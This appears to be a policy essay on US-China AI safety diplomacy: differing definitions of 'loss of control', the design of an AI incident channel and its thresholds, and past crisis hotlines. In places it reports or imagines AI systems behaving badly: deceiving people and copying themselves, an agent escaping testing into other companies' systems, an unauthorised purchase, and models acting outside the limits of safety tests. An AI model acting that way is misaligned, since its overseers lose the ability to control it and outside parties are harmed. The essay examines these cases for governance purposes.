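The American and Chinese experts ended up with two parallel glossaries, though China Daily has described the result as a shared one. Brookings' *Glossary of Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains only the American experts' definitions and links to the Chinese ones. None of the definitions is official. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks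 (Part I)* (2025).

"Loss of control" shows why they might have preferred separate definitions. The American experts define it as a situation in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system can deceive them or copy itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. Chinese authors generally treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how they define control.

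Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's bank account buys something without permission, and an employee notices and stops it a minute later. By the American definition this is probably not a loss of control, because the employee could step in, but it would be for a Chinese expert who defines control as human approval of every purchase. An agreement to report every "loss of control" would leave the two governments with different ideas of what they had promised.

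If the experts had written a single definition vague enough for everyone to accept, it would have hidden this disagreement. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently". That seems a sensible aim for unofficial talks, but officials deciding whether to send a warning will need one definition, or at least a table showing which Chinese category matches which American one.

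The glossaries do not yet help them much. The American one comes from a dialogue about national security, and many of its entries are military. It has no entry for "AI incident"; the closest entry is "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Some of its thresholds are very high. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A cyberattack that killed a million Americans would fall far short of the population threshold.

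The American name for AI, "Super Intelligence", could also cause confusion. The US text on the new incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, refers to "SI incidents". Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, so a Chinese engineer could reasonably wonder whether a faulty chatbot counts. The officials who run the channel can fix this with one sentence saying that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. Drafting that sentence would be a good first task for a terminology group.

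### What the incident channel still needs

Each government's text covers the AI incident channel in one sentence. In the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the sentence is at the end of the seventh item and commits the two countries to establishing "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It does not define an incident or specify what should trigger a warning, whether sending one is mandatory, which agencies will staff the channel, how fast they must respond or when the channel will open.

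The same Chinese document says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It does not explain which arrangement would cover a malfunctioning military AI system. A 2024 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, proposing an AI hotline gives the example of an autonomous American system in the South China Sea that loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military wants to tell China's military that whatever the system is doing is unintended.

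The definition of an incident has to come first, because it determines how often anyone will use the channel. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for IAPS before the September agreement, Karson and Koh define an incident narrowly as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

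Xiao's list is broader, covering major accidents, cyber events, unexpected behaviour by advanced models and notices about vulnerabilities. Vulnerability notices are the most sensitive of these, because a government that tells a rival about an unrepaired flaw may be giving it a way to attack. But the narrow definition would miss some useful warnings. Xiao describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. An event like that might not need a large-scale response, but if the second company were in China, its government would want to know that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped during testing.

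Karson and Koh have suggestions for most of the other gaps. They would put the channel in civilian agencies because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military channels. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's leading AI regulator. The two sides would use the channel for regular, non-emergency exchanges so that staff could get to know each other and test the equipment. Xiao would start more simply, with a named emergency contact in each relevant agency. That could be ready sooner, but it would still need a duty rota in case a contact is asleep or has changed jobs.

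As an illustration, suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese logistics company. The American company discovers this six hours later. A useful first warning would contain:

- when the break-in began, and when the American company discovered it;
- which of the Chinese company's systems the agent reached, and the internet addresses it used, so that engineers can find it in their records;
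- what it copied, changed or left behind, as far as anyone knows;
- whether the agent has stopped, and whether copies of it may still be running;
- what the Chinese company should do immediately, such as cancelling certain passwords;
- whom to call, and when the next update will come.

The warning should leave out the model's design, test scores and prompts, and details of any other target. The Americans need not apologise or accept legal liability in it, since lawyers would take days to approve the wording. It is harder to decide how much to say about the flaw the agent used, because the Chinese company needs to know enough to close it, but other companies may have the same flaw. In the first warning, the Americans could name the affected program and tell the company to disconnect it, while sending the full details to whoever maintains the software.

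Karson and Koh want the channel to carry facts and avoid attribution, meaning arguments about who was responsible. In this example, though, the most important message, that the break-in was an accident, is a claim about responsibility. The Chinese government could not simply believe it, because a state caught spying might say the same. But it could check the times and addresses against the logistics company's records, and it would have more reason to believe a warning that arrived before anyone in China had noticed the break-in.

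That depends on how quickly the American company tells its own government. If the company spends two days consulting its lawyers before it calls Washington, even a channel staffed around the clock will deliver the warning two days late. Xiao calls this kind of problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about the risks of advanced AI but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. Karson and Koh concede that systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for those systems could take too long.

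## Judging what such cooperation can achieve

Staffing the incident channel, agreeing on terms and comparing testing methods would fulfil most of what the two governments' advisers ask, but it might still achieve little. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the talks and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. She would judge them instead as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk that an accident escalates. By that standard, the talks must address something dangerous and officials must keep using them when relations are bad, even if they don't slow either country's AI development.

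### Whether the safe topics matter

An agenda chosen for its low sensitivity may leave out the most serious risks. A survey by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, provides some evidence on this. The newsletter ChinaTalk published it shortly before the September 2026 summit. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six took part in Track II work on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for both feasibility (the chance that official talks could make real progress on it) and value (its importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

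Four topics led on the two scores combined:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could make worse;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

This is very different from evaluation methods and glossaries. But the former officials were much more pessimistic about feasibility than the Track II group. They rated only two topics above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. So the other three leading topics rank highly because of their value or the Track II group's optimism. A combined score can hide this, because a topic with 2 for feasibility and 5 for value has the same average as one with 3.5 for both.

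The survey is also very small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional connections and referrals. If one of the seven former officials had given a topic 4 instead of 2, that group's average would have risen by almost 0.3. All seven had served the American government, so their scores are American guesses about what China would accept. Kimmel took some of the topics from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, so it is less surprising that both studies favour official talks on non-state actors.

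The panel did not rate sensitivity, so its results cannot show that the low-sensitivity rule is wrong. Officials can also discuss the same topic at different depths. On bioweapons, they could start by agreeing that AI help for terrorists is a shared danger. They could then compare what kinds of request a model should refuse, and who checks this before the model is released. The test questions themselves, which a terrorist might find useful, would come much later. Kimmel recommends something similar: a working group that begins with easy information sharing and moves on to technical cooperation.

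That answers only part of the criticism. The panel scored the value of whole topics, but much of that value may come from the deeper discussions that screening rules out. Two governments learn nothing by agreeing that terrorists should not have bioweapons, and would learn a little more by comparing refusal policies. The low-sensitivity rule therefore works better for limiting how deep the talks go than for choosing their topics.

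Xiao gives two examples of serious topics that the governments could address in little depth. They could name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. A list that put hospitals off limits would reveal nothing about either country's models, but it might not protect many hospitals. In 2015 the two countries promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help their own companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The same dispute would arise over a cyberattack that one government blamed on a runaway AI agent.

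Others want the talks to be far more ambitious. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the governments to discuss how fast companies develop the most advanced models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported slowing down so that safety research can catch up, but Trump has rejected the idea, according to German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Officials could discuss pacing without giving away many technical secrets, but the politics are difficult. Kimmel expects China to see proposals for a training pause as a covert way to contain its rise, and notes that China seems to be racing towards nuclear parity with the United States rather than negotiating limits while it is behind.

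### Talks beside an unchanged race

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a warning system is easily achievable but that "little will change" in the competition itself. He says companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage and the governments' security concerns will remain (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Lim and Kok also note that the proposed system excludes the private sector. This is a serious gap because companies are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong.

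Events around the talks support Harjani. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

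Then, on the Monday before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

The presidents still met warmly, so new restrictions do not necessarily stop the two sides from talking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But AI was one item on an agenda that included tariffs, farm exports and Iran, and both governments wanted to protect a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. A separate AI dialogue might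 be more fragile because the two sides would not have these other reasons to keep talking.

The main result on AI in Shenzhen concerned the military. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But he described the promise in several ways. In one version it applied to "any military decisions", and in another it was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A small drone strike might fall under only the first. It is also unclear what a human must do to be involved. Approving 200 targets in an hour on a computer's recommendation could count.

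Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, sees no contradiction in this. He writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that he worked hard to keep the American lead and that intense competition is why diplomacy is essential. Carnegie's idea of "AI safety in parallel" rests on similar reasoning. This is a good reply to anyone who expects talks to end the race, but a weaker one to Harjani's point about companies, because a company in a hurry may cut back on safety whatever its government has said in Geneva or Shenzhen.

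Three proposals would involve companies. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose giving industry representatives seats in the dialogue's subgroups. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers for public comments, as it did before setting up a trade board with China. One of the proposed questions is which safety efforts would work less well without the other government. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Abiri's topic would affect companies most directly, provided each government then made the duties binding at home.

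### Hotlines that nobody answered

The United States and China have a poor record of reaching each other in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kimmel adds that the bombing and the later collision between an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese jet each led to a major pullback from contact. In 2022, China suspended climate talks and a series of military and law enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

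The clearest failure came in 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was more successful. The two governments agreed to it in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their communications were. The Soviet embassy had been sending its messages home by telegram and relied on a messenger who might be delayed on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Lawfare. But when they set it up, both countries had just come close to nuclear war and knew how dangerous a delay could be, whereas the United States and China have not yet had a comparable scare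 over AI.

An AI warning might have a better chance of being answered than Austin's call in 2023, when the Americans wanted an explanation that the Chinese may not have wanted to give. A warning about an AI accident would come from the country whose system had caused it, and the other country would have a selfish reason to listen. But in 1999 the Americans were also trying to reach the country they had harmed. A government may not answer if it is angry enough or suspects the accident was deliberate.

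Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao argues that an incident channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not "strategic mutual trust". Both clearly are vulnerable, since the German Marshall Fund lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that have acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that "substance" would come only once the two sides had built trust. The two views are compatible if Sun is talking about warnings and Chen about harder subjects, such as distillation and AI weapons. For example, a Chinese official could check a list of internet addresses in a warning without trusting the Americans who sent it.

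That official does need permission to call, and practice in doing so. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis comes. Officials who speak every month know that the number works and are more likely to recognise an unusual message.

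Godek and Elmgren look for a precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that the two countries can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful out of it. This is encouraging, but China cancelled the maritime talks along with others in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. A habit of talking may make it easier to restart talks after a dispute, but it does not prevent a government from breaking them off.

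The incident channel has no such habit to support it yet. The September agreement left questions about staffing and thresholds open, and the governments had still not publicly answered them in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Who sets the terms

Bessent's statements lend some support to Xiao's complaint that Beijing had let Washington shape the agenda. In May he told CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted that the talks would be taking place if China were ahead. By November he expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions,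 but China's public summary listed neither topic.

Since Xiao wrote, something like a Chinese agenda has appeared. In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account tied to Chinese state television, set out three directions for the next round. The two countries would first work out how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control. They would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. Finally, they would bring more countries into the discussion, with China participating fully.

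This is not an official position, though the account says it spoke to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It goes further than the September agreement on incidents by calling for consequences for a side that fails to report. American officials might hesitate to accept that, because a late warning from an American company could then put the US government in breach. But the first two directions are close to what both American and Chinese advisers have recommended, so the agenda need not belong to either side. The third could cause more trouble, because a discussion among many countries would be slower and less suited to exchanging confidential warnings.

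American sceptics have the opposite worry, that China gains from the talks while giving up little. Kimmel summarises their case. Long negotiations delay any change to the status quo, which may be what Beijing wants, and let China present itself as a responsible power. An agreement may also be worth little if the two countries define its terms differently. Critics point to China's slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and cyber theft. They also worry, as RAND does, that technical exchanges could leak useful knowledge.

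R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks about shared concerns and crisis channels but warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits, which rivals could use to catch up. It mentions two treaties that began with talks, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention. Japan abandoned the naval treaty in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the convention. Both cases illustrate the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check. They are much less relevant to an exchange of warnings, since a country that receives a warning has not agreed to give anything up.

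The argument about delay is also weaker than it was. Stalling helps China only if the United States holds back during the talks, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the presidents met. Kimmel advises leaving export controls to the economic talks, where the governments already discuss them, and dealing with censorship by developing countermeasures at home.

Former US officials make a more self-interested case for talking. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says dialogue is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether the United States wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington,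 but in Beijing it would confirm the suspicion that safety talks are a form of inspection, and the Chinese side would probably respond by sending people who know less. If American officials learn which risks worry Chinese developers, their counterparts will also learn which risks worry American ones. The benefit Chu describes is real, but the talks will last longer if each side expects both to gain about equally.

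### Signs that an exchange is working

The contact procedure is the easiest thing to check. Each side can call the other without notice, at night or on a public holiday, and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. If Beijing answers in ten minutes on an ordinary Tuesday but takes nine hours during the Spring Festival, the officials know that holiday coverage needs fixing. Repeating the test during a dispute, such as the week after new chip restrictions, is more important because earlier channels have failed at such times.

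A lack of warnings may mean that nothing has happened or that officials are afraid to send them. Officials can compare the warnings they received with the cross-border incidents that later became public. If newspapers and companies reported five incidents in a year and the channel carried warnings of only one, it is not working, even if the monthly calls are cordial. After a real warning, the two sides should also meet to review how they handled it. Such reviews are one of the four functions Godek and Elmgren propose for their dialogue. A review that leads to a clearer form or a shorter deadline is good evidence that both governments take the channel seriously.

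Cooperation on evaluation can be judged by whether it changes what testers do. A Chinese company might begin stating how many attempts its model had at each task, or an American institute might rewrite a test after hearing that models could recognise it. Published results provide a rough baseline. According to a column in Jewish World Review that cites Concordia AI, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release in the previous year. A rise to eight would be welcome, but it could result from new Chinese rules or customer pressure rather than cooperation. To learn more, the organisers of an exchange can ask the testers six months after a meeting what they changed and where the idea came from.
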